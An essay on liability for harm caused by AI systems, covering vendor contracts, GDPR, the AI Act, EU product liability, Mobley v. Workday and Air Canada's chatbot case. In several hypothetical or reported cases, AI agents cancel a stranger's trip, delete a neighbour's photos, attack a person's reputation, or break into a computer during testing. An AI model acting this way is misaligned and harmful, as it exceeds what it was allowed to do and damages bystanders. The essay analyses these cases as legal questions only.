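Usage rules also shift losses to the customer. A customer that breaks Anthropic's rules must cover any resulting claim, and Anthropic may suspend its access. A rule against rejecting applicants without human review therefore protects the model developer financially, even if the developer never checks whether customers follow it.

The terms for AI agents assign responsibility to the customer more directly. OpenAI's November terms make users responsible for what their agents do and share on their behalf, and for supervising them in proportion to the possible consequences. AWS's terms for one of its data agents make the customer responsible for all decisions and actions taken in connection with it. So if a customer's booking agent cancels a stranger's trip, the company that supplied the agent can argue that the customer is responsible. The stranger isn't bound by those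 terms, but they may determine whether the company or the customer ultimately pays him.

### Logs, audits and complaints

Nadia's employer may want the exact request that produced her score of 54, but the audits in standard terms are for checking security and the handling of personal data. OpenAI's terms, for example, give the customer no right to the log of a particular score. Its 2025 agreement offers customers a yearly security report. Its data processing terms (OpenAI, 2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, also allow one inspection a year, at the customer's expense, to check whether OpenAI handles personal data as agreed. Where the law permits, OpenAI may provide a summary of its own audit reports instead.

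The vendor should therefore keep its own copy of each request and reply, and the employer should require this in the contract. The model developer or cloud company may not keep its copy for long. According to a machine-written summary by ConductAtlas (2026), AWS's June terms let it store some models' inputs and outputs for up to 30 days, and only to detect abuse.

If Nadia writes to OpenAI about her data, OpenAI will tell its customer, the vendor, and may refer her to the vendor, but it won't answer her request without the vendor's permission.

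A subpoena would reach further, but the contracts give companies reasons to resist it. Anthropic treats its customers' inputs and outputs as confidential. If a court orders Anthropic to disclose them, it must notify the customer, unless the law forbids it, and cooperate with the customer's efforts to narrow the order. AWS charges a customer for the hours its staff spend answering subpoenas in cases about that customer's use of its services, so a vendor could be billed when an applicant subpoenas AWS for evidence.

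### What data protection law adds

Article 28 of the GDPR requires a controller and its processor to have a written contract, which can be electronic. The contract must set out what the processor will do with the data and for how long. It must also require the processor to follow the controller's documented instructions, help answer people's requests, allow audits, and delete or return the data at the end. If the vendor's contract with Nadia's employer doesn't cover access requests, both companies are in breach.

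The processor must also impose the same data protection duties on its subprocessors. The controller's right to approve these subprocessors can be a formality. OpenAI's customers approve its whole list in advance and have 30 days to object to a new one. If a customer objects and the two sides can't agree on a solution, either may end the affected service, so an employer or vendor that depends on the model has little bargaining power.

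Article 28's rule that a processor stays "fully liable" for its subprocessors can also be read in more than one way. OpenAI accepts responsibility for its subprocessors, but only up to the liability cap in the main contract. Companies commonly read "fully liable" as settling who is responsible for a subprocessor, not how much the processor must pay. This reading favors processors and fits poorly with the word "fully". Under either reading, the cap can't reduce any compensation the GDPR entitles Nadia to.

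### What the AI Act will add

Article 25 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to meet the Act's rules. A vendor of hiring software, for example, can't show that its product meets those rules if the model developer won't tell it how the model behaves. Suppliers of free open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

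If an employer becomes the provider by reworking the vendor's software, the original provider must cooperate with the employer and share the necessary information, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A model developer's ban on certain uses might count as specifying this.

For hiring software, these duties start on 2 December 2027 with the other delayed rules, and the same exemption for existing products applies. The article doesn't require the supplier to share its customer's losses, so a model developer could provide excellent documentation and still keep its liability cap at €15,000.

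### Who bears a loss of €400,000?

Suppose the employer that rejected Nadia pays her €400,000. This is far more than most rejected applicants could expect, but a large sum makes the effect of the clauses easy to see. The vendor was wholly at fault because its extraction software dropped qualifications from some applicants' CVs, and the employer could not have noticed. The contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, €60,000.

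The employer claims the €400,000 from the vendor and gets €60,000. It has to cover the remaining €340,000 itself, although it did nothing wrong in this example. If the vendor had given an uncapped indemnity for discrimination claims, the vendor would have to repay the full €400,000, leaving aside legal costs.

An indemnity is worth only as much as the company that gave it can pay. If the vendor is insolvent and its creditors get 5% of what it owes them, the employer would get €20,000 under the uncapped indemnity, or €3,000 (5% of €60,000) with the cap.

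| Contract | Vendor's finances | Vendor pays | Employer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of €60,000 | Solvent | €60,000 | €340,000 |
| Uncapped indemnity | Solvent | €400,000 | €0 |
| Cap of €60,000 | Insolvent, pays 5% | €3,000 | €397,000 |
| Uncapped indemnity | Insolvent, pays 5% | €20,000 | €380,000 |

In general, if *L* is the loss, *C* the cap and *r* the share of its debts that the vendor can pay, the employer bears *L* − *r* × min(*L*, *C*). Raising the cap above the loss changes nothing, and a high cap helps little when *r* is close to zero. When the vendor is a two-year-old start-up, its ability to pay may matter more to the employer than the cap they negotiate.

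If the model developer caused the loss, for instance through a faulty update, it may still bear the smallest share. Assume the vendor is responsible to the employer for its suppliers. The vendor pays the employer €60,000 and then claims against the developer, whose liability is capped at €15,000. The developer bears at most €15,000, the vendor at least €45,000 and the employer still €340,000. If the developer sold its model "as is" and broke no promise, the vendor may not recover even the €15,000.

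Nadia has her money in all these cases because the employer could pay. If the employer had gone bankrupt before paying her, she might not have been able to collect on the vendor's indemnity, because the vendor made that promise to the employer.

### What do real contracts contain?

The best-known figures come from TermScout, a company that rates technology contracts. Olga Mack, in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, an article for CodeX, Stanford University's centre for legal informatics, compares a sample of AI vendors' contracts with contracts for software sold as an online service:

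| Share of contracts in which | AI vendors | Online software generally |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor caps its own liability | 88% | 81% |
| The customer's liability has a cap | 38% | 44% |
| The vendor promises to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| The vendor promises that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| The vendor claims more rights to use data than the service needs | 92% | 63% |

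The AI contracts look worse for customers in every row, although the difference in the first is small. Thirty-three percent of AI vendors offered an indemnity for intellectual property claims, a share that Mack also describes as below the norm for online software. The figure for data use could matter directly to applicants, because a vendor that uses their CVs for its own purposes may have to answer their questions as a data controller.

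These percentages are weaker evidence than they look. Mack doesn't state how many AI contracts were in the sample or how the vendors were chosen. He also says AI vendors' caps are lower than usual but gives no typical amount. Mack is TermScout's chief executive, according to an author note on Xira, so the analysis isn't independent of the company that supplied the data. TermScout's *We Don't Score AI Clauses (Yet). Here's Why* explains that the company doesn't rate AI clauses because it lacks benchmarks for them. The article does report that most online software contracts cap liability at 12 months' fees.

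A sample's mix of standard forms and negotiated deals also matters. Legal Evolution's *What is market for limitation of vendor liability* (2022) used 880 vendor forms, 117 customer forms and 289 negotiated agreements from TermScout, and treated only the negotiated agreements as showing where the market settles. Mack gives no such breakdown for AI. A bank that spends millions on software can probably get a higher liability cap than the standard form on a vendor's website offers, while Nadia's logistics company may have to accept that form.

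These data cover only what companies promised each other. They don't show how often a vendor paid after an applicant won a claim, or how often a contract dispute delayed the applicant's compensation.

### When insurers leave AI out

Companies often insure against losses that a contract leaves with them. In the first version of the example, a policy with a €25,000 excess could cover €315,000 of the employer's €340,000 loss. The insurer could then try to recover that money from the vendor, but it would normally take over the employer's claim subject to the same cap.

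That works only if the policy covers AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, drafted optional exclusions for harm arising from generative AI, which insurers can add to general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professional firms. It excludes claims arising from the use of AI by any person or company, so a customer might lose cover because of a tool its supplier used.

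A rejected job applicant's claim usually falls under a separate insurance policy for employment claims. An employer should check whether that policy has an AI exclusion, and whether the vendor's professional liability policy covers discrimination by its software. In England, an injured person can often claim directly from the insurer of an insolvent company, but only up to what the policy covers. An AI exclusion would therefore hurt the applicant most when the company can't pay.

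Insurers have some reason for caution, particularly about agents. The actuary James Li points out in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that agents leave sparse records and may act differently when given the same task again. In one of Li's hypothetical cases, an agent misreads a shared inbox and sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong claimant. An insurer can't easily price that risk without knowing how often such errors happen. Some insurers do sell cover designed for AI, which could help outsiders if insurers demanded good logs before selling it.

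### Colorado's limits on indemnities

Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 restricts what companies can agree on for decisions made from 1 January 2027. If a decision that software materially influenced breaks the state's discrimination laws, both the developer and the deployer may be liable, and the court divides liability between them according to their relative fault. The text that the Colorado General Assembly passed creates no new joint liability but keeps any that existing law permits, although Lieberman (2026), in *Colorado legislature passes bill to repeal and replace the Colorado AI Act*, describes this as a system without joint liability.

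Suppose a court awards an applicant $400,000 and finds the vendor 70% at fault and the employer 30%. The vendor's share is $280,000 and the employer's is $120,000. A contract term that made the employer cover the vendor's share would be void, because the act bans indemnities for a company's own discriminatory conduct. For the same reason, the vendor can't promise to cover the employer's share.

The wording is clumsy and could be read to forbid more than that, including a vendor's promise to repay the employer for losses the vendor caused. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, reads it as a ban on protecting a company from the consequences of its own discrimination. That reading makes more sense, because a vendor that repays the damage it caused isn't escaping responsibility. The act doesn't restrict insurance, so a company can still buy cover for its own share.

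The act makes an exception when customers use a system in a way the developer did not intend, document, market, advertise, configure or contract for. The developer can then still enforce an indemnity against those customers if it gave them the documentation the act requires. The act also doesn't make the developer liable for such uses. A restriction in a contract Nadia has never seen could therefore weaken her claim against the vendor.

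But a ban in the small print shouldn't by itself protect the vendor from liability. If the vendor's contract forbids automatic rejections, but its software has a setting for them and its website advertises the time they save, the vendor has configured and marketed that use. A screenshot of the advertisement could be valuable evidence.

The act doesn't mention liability caps. If an applicant sues both companies and the court finds the vendor wholly at fault, the cap doesn't limit her claim, because the vendor's agreement with the employer doesn't bind her. If the employer alone settles with her and then claims the money from the vendor, the cap may leave most of the loss with the employer, as in the €400,000 example. The employer could argue that such a cap has "the effect" of an indemnity, and the act also forbids terms with that effect. The vendor would reply that the act otherwise leaves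 contracts between businesses in force. The vendor seems to have the better argument, so companies may well be able to use a cap to shift some of the liability they can no longer shift with an indemnity.

### Should companies be free to divide the loss?

One argument for letting companies divide liability freely by contract is that unlimited liability for every use would lead a model developer to charge everyone more or refuse to serve hiring companies. A developer that earns three cents on a CV doesn't know which job the applicant wants or what cut-off the employer will choose. The employer knows the job and can decide to have a recruiter read every application. A cap on liability also lets a small vendor sign a contract without risking going out of business.

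Contract negotiations can produce safeguards as well as divide the costs of liability. National Law Review advises customers to ask for an indemnity against biased output and, if the vendor refuses, to use the refusal to negotiate for bias detection or human review. A job applicant would probably benefit more from having a recruiter read her CV than from an indemnity between the two companies.

These arguments assume that the companies negotiate and understand the risk. Many customers accept standard terms without negotiating, and Nadia's employer can't estimate the risk of instructions it isn't allowed to see. Caps also weaken the vendor's reason to be careful. Suppose the vendor could have prevented the €400,000 loss by spending €100,000 on better tests. The tests would have saved €300,000 overall, but the vendor, which expected to pay only €60,000 for the loss, would have saved €40,000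 by skipping them. Possible damage to its reputation or the risk of applicants suing it directly might have changed that calculation.

In 2023 the European Parliament proposed to protect small companies from unfair contract terms imposed by suppliers of AI components, but the final AI Act left this out. A narrower rule would be easier to defend. Companies could divide their ordinary business losses as they like, but a company that broke the law would have to repay what its customer paid an outsider as a result, even if the contract capped its liability at less. Vendors would then need more insurance and would raise their prices to cover some of the cost. That seems acceptable, since employers already bear this cost when something goes wrong, often without knowing beforehand that they would.

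Such a rule would mainly help an employer that has already paid. If the employer refuses or can't afford to pay, the applicant needs her own claim against the vendor or the model developer, and whether she has one depends on liability law.

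## Whom can an outsider hold liable?

To get compensation, an outsider has to show that she suffered a loss the law covers and that the company she is suing is responsible for it. The kind of loss largely determines which companies she can sue. A patient injured by medical software can sue the firm that made it, even if she never dealt with that firm. Nadia lost the chance of a job, and her best claims, for discrimination and misuse of her data, are mainly against the employer.

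### Software as a defective product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were careful. Software counts as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

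In the hospital case that Hopkins and colleagues imagined, an update to dictation software led another company's model to underestimate the risk of sepsis. If a patient was treated too late and lost a foot, she could sue the maker of the sepsis software without showing that anyone was careless. If the maker had built another developer's defective model into its product, she could sue that developer too, because the directive covers makers of components. The maker of the sepsis software couldn't simply blame the dictation software, because a court has to consider how other products would foreseeably affect the sepsis software.

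This list does not include operators such as the hospital. The directive doesn't make them liable merely for using a product, though ordinary negligence law still applies to them. An operator does count as a manufacturer if it built the software for its own use, or if it substantially modified someone else's product and put it back into service.

If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. This could help when a model's developer is American, because the AI Act requires most non-EU developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative.

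When several companies are liable for the same damage, each owes the patient the full amount. She can collect it from whichever company she finds, and that company can then try to recover part of it from the others. Their contracts can't reduce what they owe her. A small software firm may get a larger customer to agree not to recover money from it, but the patient can still sue both.

### The harms it leaves out

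The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of data that isn't used for professional purposes. Only people can claim under it, so a company whose systems an agent damages can't. According to the recitals, discrimination, privacy infringements and pure economic loss (losing money without any injury or damage to property) don't by themselves trigger liability.

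Few of the outsiders described so far could use the directive. Nadia's complaint is about discrimination, the passenger lost the price of a trip, Hugging Face is a company, and the attack on Shambaugh targeted his reputation. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear any resulting losses themselves. The directive doesn't cover those losses either.

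An applicant diagnosed with depression after months of automated rejections could try to claim for psychological injury. She would have to persuade a court that the hiring software lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect, and the vendor would reply that her real complaint was discrimination.

Harm caused during testing may also fall outside the directive, because a manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service. This exemption might apply when an unreleased model breaks into a stranger's computer during a test.

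### Proving a defect from outside

The patient has to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them, although she can't inspect the software. Once she has sued and shown that her claim is plausible, the defendant must disclose the relevant evidence it has. The court can make the defendant compile a new document for this purpose and present it in an easily understood form. Judges must protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may read a document. If the defendant doesn't disclose what it should, the court presumes that the product was defective.

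A court must also presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned, or if it failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered, such as a legal requirement to keep logs. Once the patient has established a defect, the court presumes it caused her injury if such a defect typically causes that kind of injury.

For complex products, the patient also only has to show that the defect or its effect is likely if proving it would be excessively difficult despite the disclosed evidence. She doesn't have to explain how the AI works to show that proof is too difficult. Hospital records might be enough if they show that risk scores fell after the dictation update for patients of doctors with certain accents. But she would need those records and probably an expert, and the company can rebut every presumption.

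The disclosure rule binds only the companies the injured person has sued. If the useful logs belong to a model developer she hasn't sued, she has to add that developer to the case or rely on national procedure.

Manufacturers can escape liability by proving that even the most advanced scientific knowledge could not have revealed the defect, although countries may restrict this defence. Showing that the defect arrived in a later software update they controlled is not a defence. According to a recital, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour also remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. An AI company would therefore struggle to defend itself by arguing that nobody could have predicted what its agent would do.

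### If the seller won't name its supplier

Suppose a neighbour's AI agent gets into a man's photo library and deletes 20 years of family pictures. The neighbour bought the agent from a reseller in Lyon whose website doesn't identify the maker. The man can ask the reseller to name either a liable company in the EU or its own supplier. If the reseller names neither within one month, it is liable as if it had made the agent.

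If the reseller names its supplier, the man can send that supplier the same letter. With three resellers in a row, this might take three months, but he wouldn't need a court order. Every reseller has a strong reason to record where its products come from. The rule also covers online marketplaces that make a product look like their own.

An injured outsider has three years to sue, starting when he knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who could be liable. So the period doesn't run out while he is still reasonably searching for the maker, but his claim normally expires ten years after the product reached the market.

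Nadia can't use this rule, although it would have helped her. It covers only firms that supply a product to others, and her employer only uses the software. The directive also doesn't cover her loss.

### Which countries have adopted it?

A directive binds private companies only through national laws. By about September 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had passed theirs, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had shown no public sign of progress. Germany's parliament voted on its law on 8 October, bringing the total to at least four. The number may be higher, since the Netherlands and Slovakia were also well advanced.

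Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that, as of 4 December, Austria's government still hadn't sent a bill to parliament. An Austrian victim may therefore have to rely on the old law at first. Courts must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the victim might be able to sue the state for its delay. Neither option is as good as a clear claim against the manufacturer.

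National laws should be nearly identical because the directive forbids stricter or milder rules on most points. But Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) note that Finland and Sweden have drafted versions that omit the word "excessive" from the rule on cases that are difficult to prove. The omission would help claimants if the EU's courts accept it.

Products already on the market stay under the 1985 rules, which don't expressly mention software. An AI product may not stay under them for long, because it counts as a new product once an update changes it substantially.

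### Claims over data and discrimination

Article 82 of the GDPR is more useful to Nadia because it covers non-material damage as well as lost money. She must prove that a company broke the regulation, that she suffered damage and that the breach caused it. The company can avoid liability only by proving that it wasn't responsible in any way. Nadia could argue that the employer kept inaccurate data by losing her diploma, or that it made a fully automated decision without the required safeguards.

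The employer is liable as controller. If the vendor is only a processor, it is liable when it has broken a duty the GDPR gives to processors or departed from the employer's lawful instructions. If both are responsible for the same damage, each owes Nadia the full amount, and whichever pays can recover the other's share. So she could win full compensation from the employer without learning the vendor's name.

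Damage is harder to prove. The CJEU held in 2023 that a breach alone isn't enough, although the damage doesn't have to be serious. In 2025, in a case where a bank had mistakenly revealed a job applicant's salary negotiations to a third person, it held that negative feelings such as annoyance can count if the claimant proves she had them. To get lost wages, Nadia would have to show that she would probably have been hired. Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested in 2024 that €100 might be appropriate for mere loss of control over leaked data.

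She can get more under discrimination law if she has evidence that the software disadvantaged her because of her sex, ethnicity, age or another protected characteristic. If she wouldn't have got the job even without discrimination, a German court can award her up to three months' salary, and she doesn't have to prove that the employer was at fault. But the Federal Labour Court held in 2014 that only the employer owes this compensation, even when a recruitment agency handled the applications. By the same reasoning, a software vendor presumably wouldn't owe it either.

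The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped with claims like these. It covered fault-based claims, including those for discrimination. Courts could have ordered a high-risk system's provider or user to disclose evidence, even before a lawsuit. In some cases they would also have presumed that a company's breach of its duties had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so claims that the Product Liability Directive leaves out get help with evidence from neither directive.

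Some members of the European Parliament want to revive the proposal. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules in October, and that the Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants them to cover testing. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, answered that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. That is a weak answer for Nadia, because the Act lets authorities fine companies but gives her no right to compensation.

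### Mobley v. Workday

The most important American case on whether an applicant can sue the vendor directly is Derek Mobley's 2023 suit against Workday. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software, and every one turned him down. He sued none of the employers. He argues that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

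American discrimination laws mostly bind employers, but they also cover an employer's agents, meaning people or companies that act on its behalf. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed claims to proceed on the theory that Workday, the company rather than its software, was such an agent. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that she found it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated to it the traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. She refused to treat Workday as an employment agency because nothing showed that it recruited candidates for employers.

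The agent theory depends on whether the software takes part in the hiring decision, as it does when it recommends some applicants over others. A program that mechanically applies an employer's rule, such as "needs a driving licence", looks like a tool. Nadia's case would have elements of both, since the vendor's software produced her score and the employer chose the cut-off.

In May 2025 the judge conditionally certified the age claim as a collective action, which let the plaintiffs' lawyers notify other applicants. Workday can still argue later that the applicants' situations are too different for one case. According to AI Law Wiki's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the group covers applicants over 40 whom employers have rejected through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020. The page also repeats a report that the platform had handled more than 1.1 billion rejections.

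People must give written consent to join such an action, but many of those eligible don't know that Workday's software screened them. Someone who applied for a job at a bank in 2021 remembers at most the bank. Only the companies' records could show whether the bank had turned on Workday's AI features.

In July 2025 the judge therefore ordered Workday to produce a list of customers that had enabled HiredScore, a set of AI features from a company Workday had bought. The list helps applicants check whether an employer they applied to used the features. It doesn't include applicants' names and addresses, so to reach applicants, lawyers must get those from other records or rely on public notices. The plaintiffs obtained the list only after two years of litigation, far more than one rejected applicant could manage.

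The ruling of 22 June 2026 strengthened the case against the vendor. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that the plaintiffs, even those who live outside California, may use the state's anti-discrimination law because they allege that Workday designed and ran the tools from its headquarters there. The judge also rejected Workday's argument that its liability should depend on that of its customers, because under that law an agent answers directly for what it does on an employer's behalf. An applicant therefore wouldn't have to win against the employer first.

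She also let one plaintiff argue that the software uses signs such as medical leave to infer illness. She rejected a new race claim by an Asian American plaintiff and a theory about how Workday hires its own staff, because the plaintiffs had added them without her permission.

None of these rulings finds that Workday discriminated:

| Date | Ruling | What the judge did not decide |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | The agent theory can proceed | Whether Workday really made or influenced the decisions |
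| May 2025 | Lawyers can notify other older applicants | Whether the software disadvantaged them |
| July 2025 | Workday must list certain customers | Whether those customers' tools were biased |
| June 2026 | California claims can proceed | Whether the plaintiffs' account is true |

On a motion to dismiss, as in the Eightfold case, the judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true. At trial, the plaintiffs must first identify a specific practice that has a statistically significant effect on a protected group, as *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms* explains. The defence can then show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. The plaintiffs can still win by identifying a less harmful alternative that would have met the same need but that the employer refused to use.

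The statistics may be difficult because each employer can use the tools differently. The age claims are also legally risky because two federal appeals courts have held that job applicants can't sue over a neutral practice that hurts older people. Judge Lin allowed such claims, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. If the appeals court for California later sides with Workday, most of the collective action could fail after years of work.

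### False statements by a company's own AI

People harmed by a false statement can usually see who published it. In 2022, after Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Air Canada's chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline refused the discount because its policy didn't allow claims after travel. It argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

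In Moffatt v. Air Canada, the tribunal found the airline negligent because a company is responsible for all the information on its website. Moffatt didn't have to find out who had built the chatbot. But he was a customer, which made it easy to show that the airline owed him a duty of care. The decision also doesn't bind courts.

A German case comes closer to an outsider's position. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, falsely linked two publishers to scams. On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court ordered Google to stop, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026), the court reasoned that Google's system wrote the summaries in new wording, that they contained claims no source had made, and that treating them like ordinary search results would leave victims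 without a remedy. Search engines have long had some protection because they only point to what others publish, but here there was no other publisher to sue.

The court didn't accept Google's argument that users should check the summaries, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). In the Canadian case, Air Canada also failed when it pointed to the correct policy elsewhere on its website. Both decisions seem right, because someone whom a summary calls a fraudster can't make readers check it.

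The Munich order, an interim injunction, stops the statements but doesn't compensate the publishers, and any fines would go to the state. Google told reporters that the decision wasn't final and that it would appeal, Security Management reports.

### When an AI agent causes the harm

The company or person behind an AI agent may not have intended the harm it caused, so the usual claim is negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care when harm was foreseeable. An operator who gives an agent access to the internet, tells it not to ask questions and never checks its work looks careless. Proving that a model developer was careless is harder, because the victim must identify a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken and show that it would have prevented the harm.

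Negligence law also rarely compensates strangers for purely financial losses. The passenger whose trip an agent cancelled would probably do better to claim against the airline, because he has a contract with it.

A victim might also rely on agency law, which makes employers pay for wrongs their employees commit at work, even if the employer supervised them well. If courts applied this rule to AI agents, the victim wouldn't have to prove that the operator was careless. But an AI agent isn't a legal person, so it can't be an employee or a legal agent, and courts would have to extend the rule by analogy. There is a good case for doing so, because a firm that replaces a clerk with software shouldn't owe strangers less when the software makes the same mistakes a clerk would.

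Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. American courts apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives. They might apply it to a model that can break into computer systems, but almost certainly not to an agent that books flights.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm wasn't foreseeable, that something else caused it or that another company shares the blame. The law doesn't create a new claim, so it helps only a person who can already identify a defendant and prove the rest of her case.

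### The debate in Washington

In autumn 2026 the Trump administration argued that lawsuits would hold AI companies accountable better than new regulations would. Stanciuc (2026) reports doubts about this in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. The main American hacking law requires intent, which is hard to show when an agent acts by itself. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent might do something a person would be prosecuted for, and that current law might hold nobody responsible.

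Lawsuits can't replace regulation if victims have no claim, so members of Congress have proposed new grounds for suing. Under a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, a developer would have to pay if it hadn't reasonably restricted its model's ability to hack. Representative Lori Trahan's draft bill would make developers pay for harm even if they took reasonable care. Victims would find Trahan's rule much easier to use, because they wouldn't need to know what happened inside the company.

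The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, a term that fits bystanders almost exactly, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The draft would not override stronger state laws, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. It had one Republican backer in early December, and neither it nor the other proposals had become law.

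### Which company should pay?

Suppose Nadia wins a claim worth €10,000. The employer was 30% responsible, the vendor 60% and the model developer 10%, but she knows only of the employer's involvement. If each company owes her just its own share, as in Colorado when no other law makes them jointly liable, she can collect only €3,000 until she identifies the other two.

One alternative is to make the operator, here the employer, pay the full €10,000 first. As with the duty to explain decisions, this suits applicants because they know who the employer is. The employer also saved money on recruiters and, unlike the applicants, can bargain with the vendor. The Air Canada case shows how simple this is for the victim.

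Holding the operator liable first fails when nobody can find the operator, or when the operator is a private person with no money. MJ Rathbun's operator, for example, is still anonymous. Operators also can't repair the model, so making them pay puts only indirect pressure on the company that can.

Others would hold the developer liable. A model developer can fix a fault for every user at once and usually knows its model's weaknesses best. It also tends to have more money than a person running an agent at home. If thousands of operators each cause a small loss with the same model, few victims will sue, and the developer may be the only party for which better safety work is worthwhile.

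But Nadia doesn't know who developed the model, and the developer had no say in the employer's cut-off. There may also be no developer to sue if the operator altered a free model and runs it on his own computer.

Under joint liability, Nadia can collect the full €10,000 from the employer, which can then try to recover €7,000 from the others. If she knew only of the vendor, she could collect the full amount from it instead.

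| The outsider can identify only | Operator pays first | Developer pays | Joint liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator | Yes, if it has the money | No | Yes, if it shares responsibility and has the money |
| The vendor | No | Only if the law counts vendors as developers | Yes, on the same conditions |
| The model developer | No | Yes, if it has the money | Yes, on the same conditions |
| A cloud company that only stored files | No | No | No |

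The main objection is that a company with a small share of the blame may have to pay everything. If the vendor and the employer both went bankrupt, the model developer would owe €10,000 despite being only 10% at fault. That is harsh, but somebody has to bear the risk of bankruptcy. The companies chose to do business with each other and can check each other's finances or buy insurance, while Nadia chose none of them. Caps and indemnities may still leave one company paying more than its fair share, but that is a dispute between the companies.

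Joint liability is therefore the best of the three for an outsider, provided that a company pays only if it contributed to the harm. The EU already uses it for defective products and data protection breaches. This leaves a gap for discrimination and purely financial losses, where a job applicant may have a claim only against the employer and a bystander may have no claim.

It doesn't help somebody who can identify only a company that did nothing wrong. For commercial chains, lawmakers could extend the Product Liability Directive's one-month rule to operators. An employer that didn't name its vendor within a month would then be liable for the vendor's faults as well as its own. Cloud hosts should instead release a customer's name only under a court order. Shambaugh would still have needed such an order to sue the agent's operator, but he could have sued the developer of the model that wrote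 the attack without one if he could show that the developer was also responsible.

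## Does redress work?

Redress works if the people an AI system has wronged learn that it was involved, reach a company or office that can act, get a decision, and receive a remedy while it can still help them. Judging a complaints channel by that standard requires counting everyone the system harmed, which hardly anyone does. For example, if an employer reports that it upheld half of last year's complaints about its hiring software, that figure covers only the people who complained.

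### A channel with a 50% success rate

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 applicants whom faulty software wrongly rejected, half learn that AI played a part, and 40% of those find the right party. Of these 200 people, 20% complain, and half of the complaints succeed, so 20 of the original 1,000 applicants succeed.

| Stage | Share who get through | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly rejected | | 1,000 |
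| Learn of the AI | 50% | 500 |
| Find the right party | 40% | 200 |
| Complain | 20% | 40 |
| Get redress | 50% | 20 |

The channel's reported success rate is 50%, but only 2% of the harmed people got redress (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.02).

Because the rates multiply, fixing one stage has a limited effect. If the employer upheld every complaint, or if every applicant learned about the AI, either change alone would raise the share of harmed people who get redress to 4%. Even if 90% got through each of the four stages, about a third of harmed people would get nothing.

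The success rate can also rise while the complaint channel gets worse. Suppose the employer replaces a short complaint form with a long one that asks for evidence. Only the 20 people with the best documents complain, and 15 of them win. The employer can advertise a 75% success rate, although the share of harmed people who get redress has fallen to 1.5%.

The number of complaints is no better as a measure. One employer could receive 40 complaints because it harmed 1,000 people and 4% complained, and another because it harmed 50 and 80% complained. Their annual reports would look the same, although the first has a serious problem and the second has a small one that its complaints channel handles well. Neither report would show whether the remedies came in time. If the employer had already filled half of the jobs when it decided the complaints, ten of the 20 applicants whose complaints succeeded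 got an apology or some money but no chance at the job.

### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 is a rare case in which outsiders have checked several of these stages. Since July 2023, it has applied to employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people in the city. They must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias each year, and they must publish a summary of the results. They must also tell candidates about the tool, including which qualifications and characteristics it assesses.

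The auditor compares how the tool treats different sexes and ethnic groups. If it advances 50% of men and 35% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.7, which is below the four-fifths rule of thumb. The law doesn't forbid that result, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.7 has complied.

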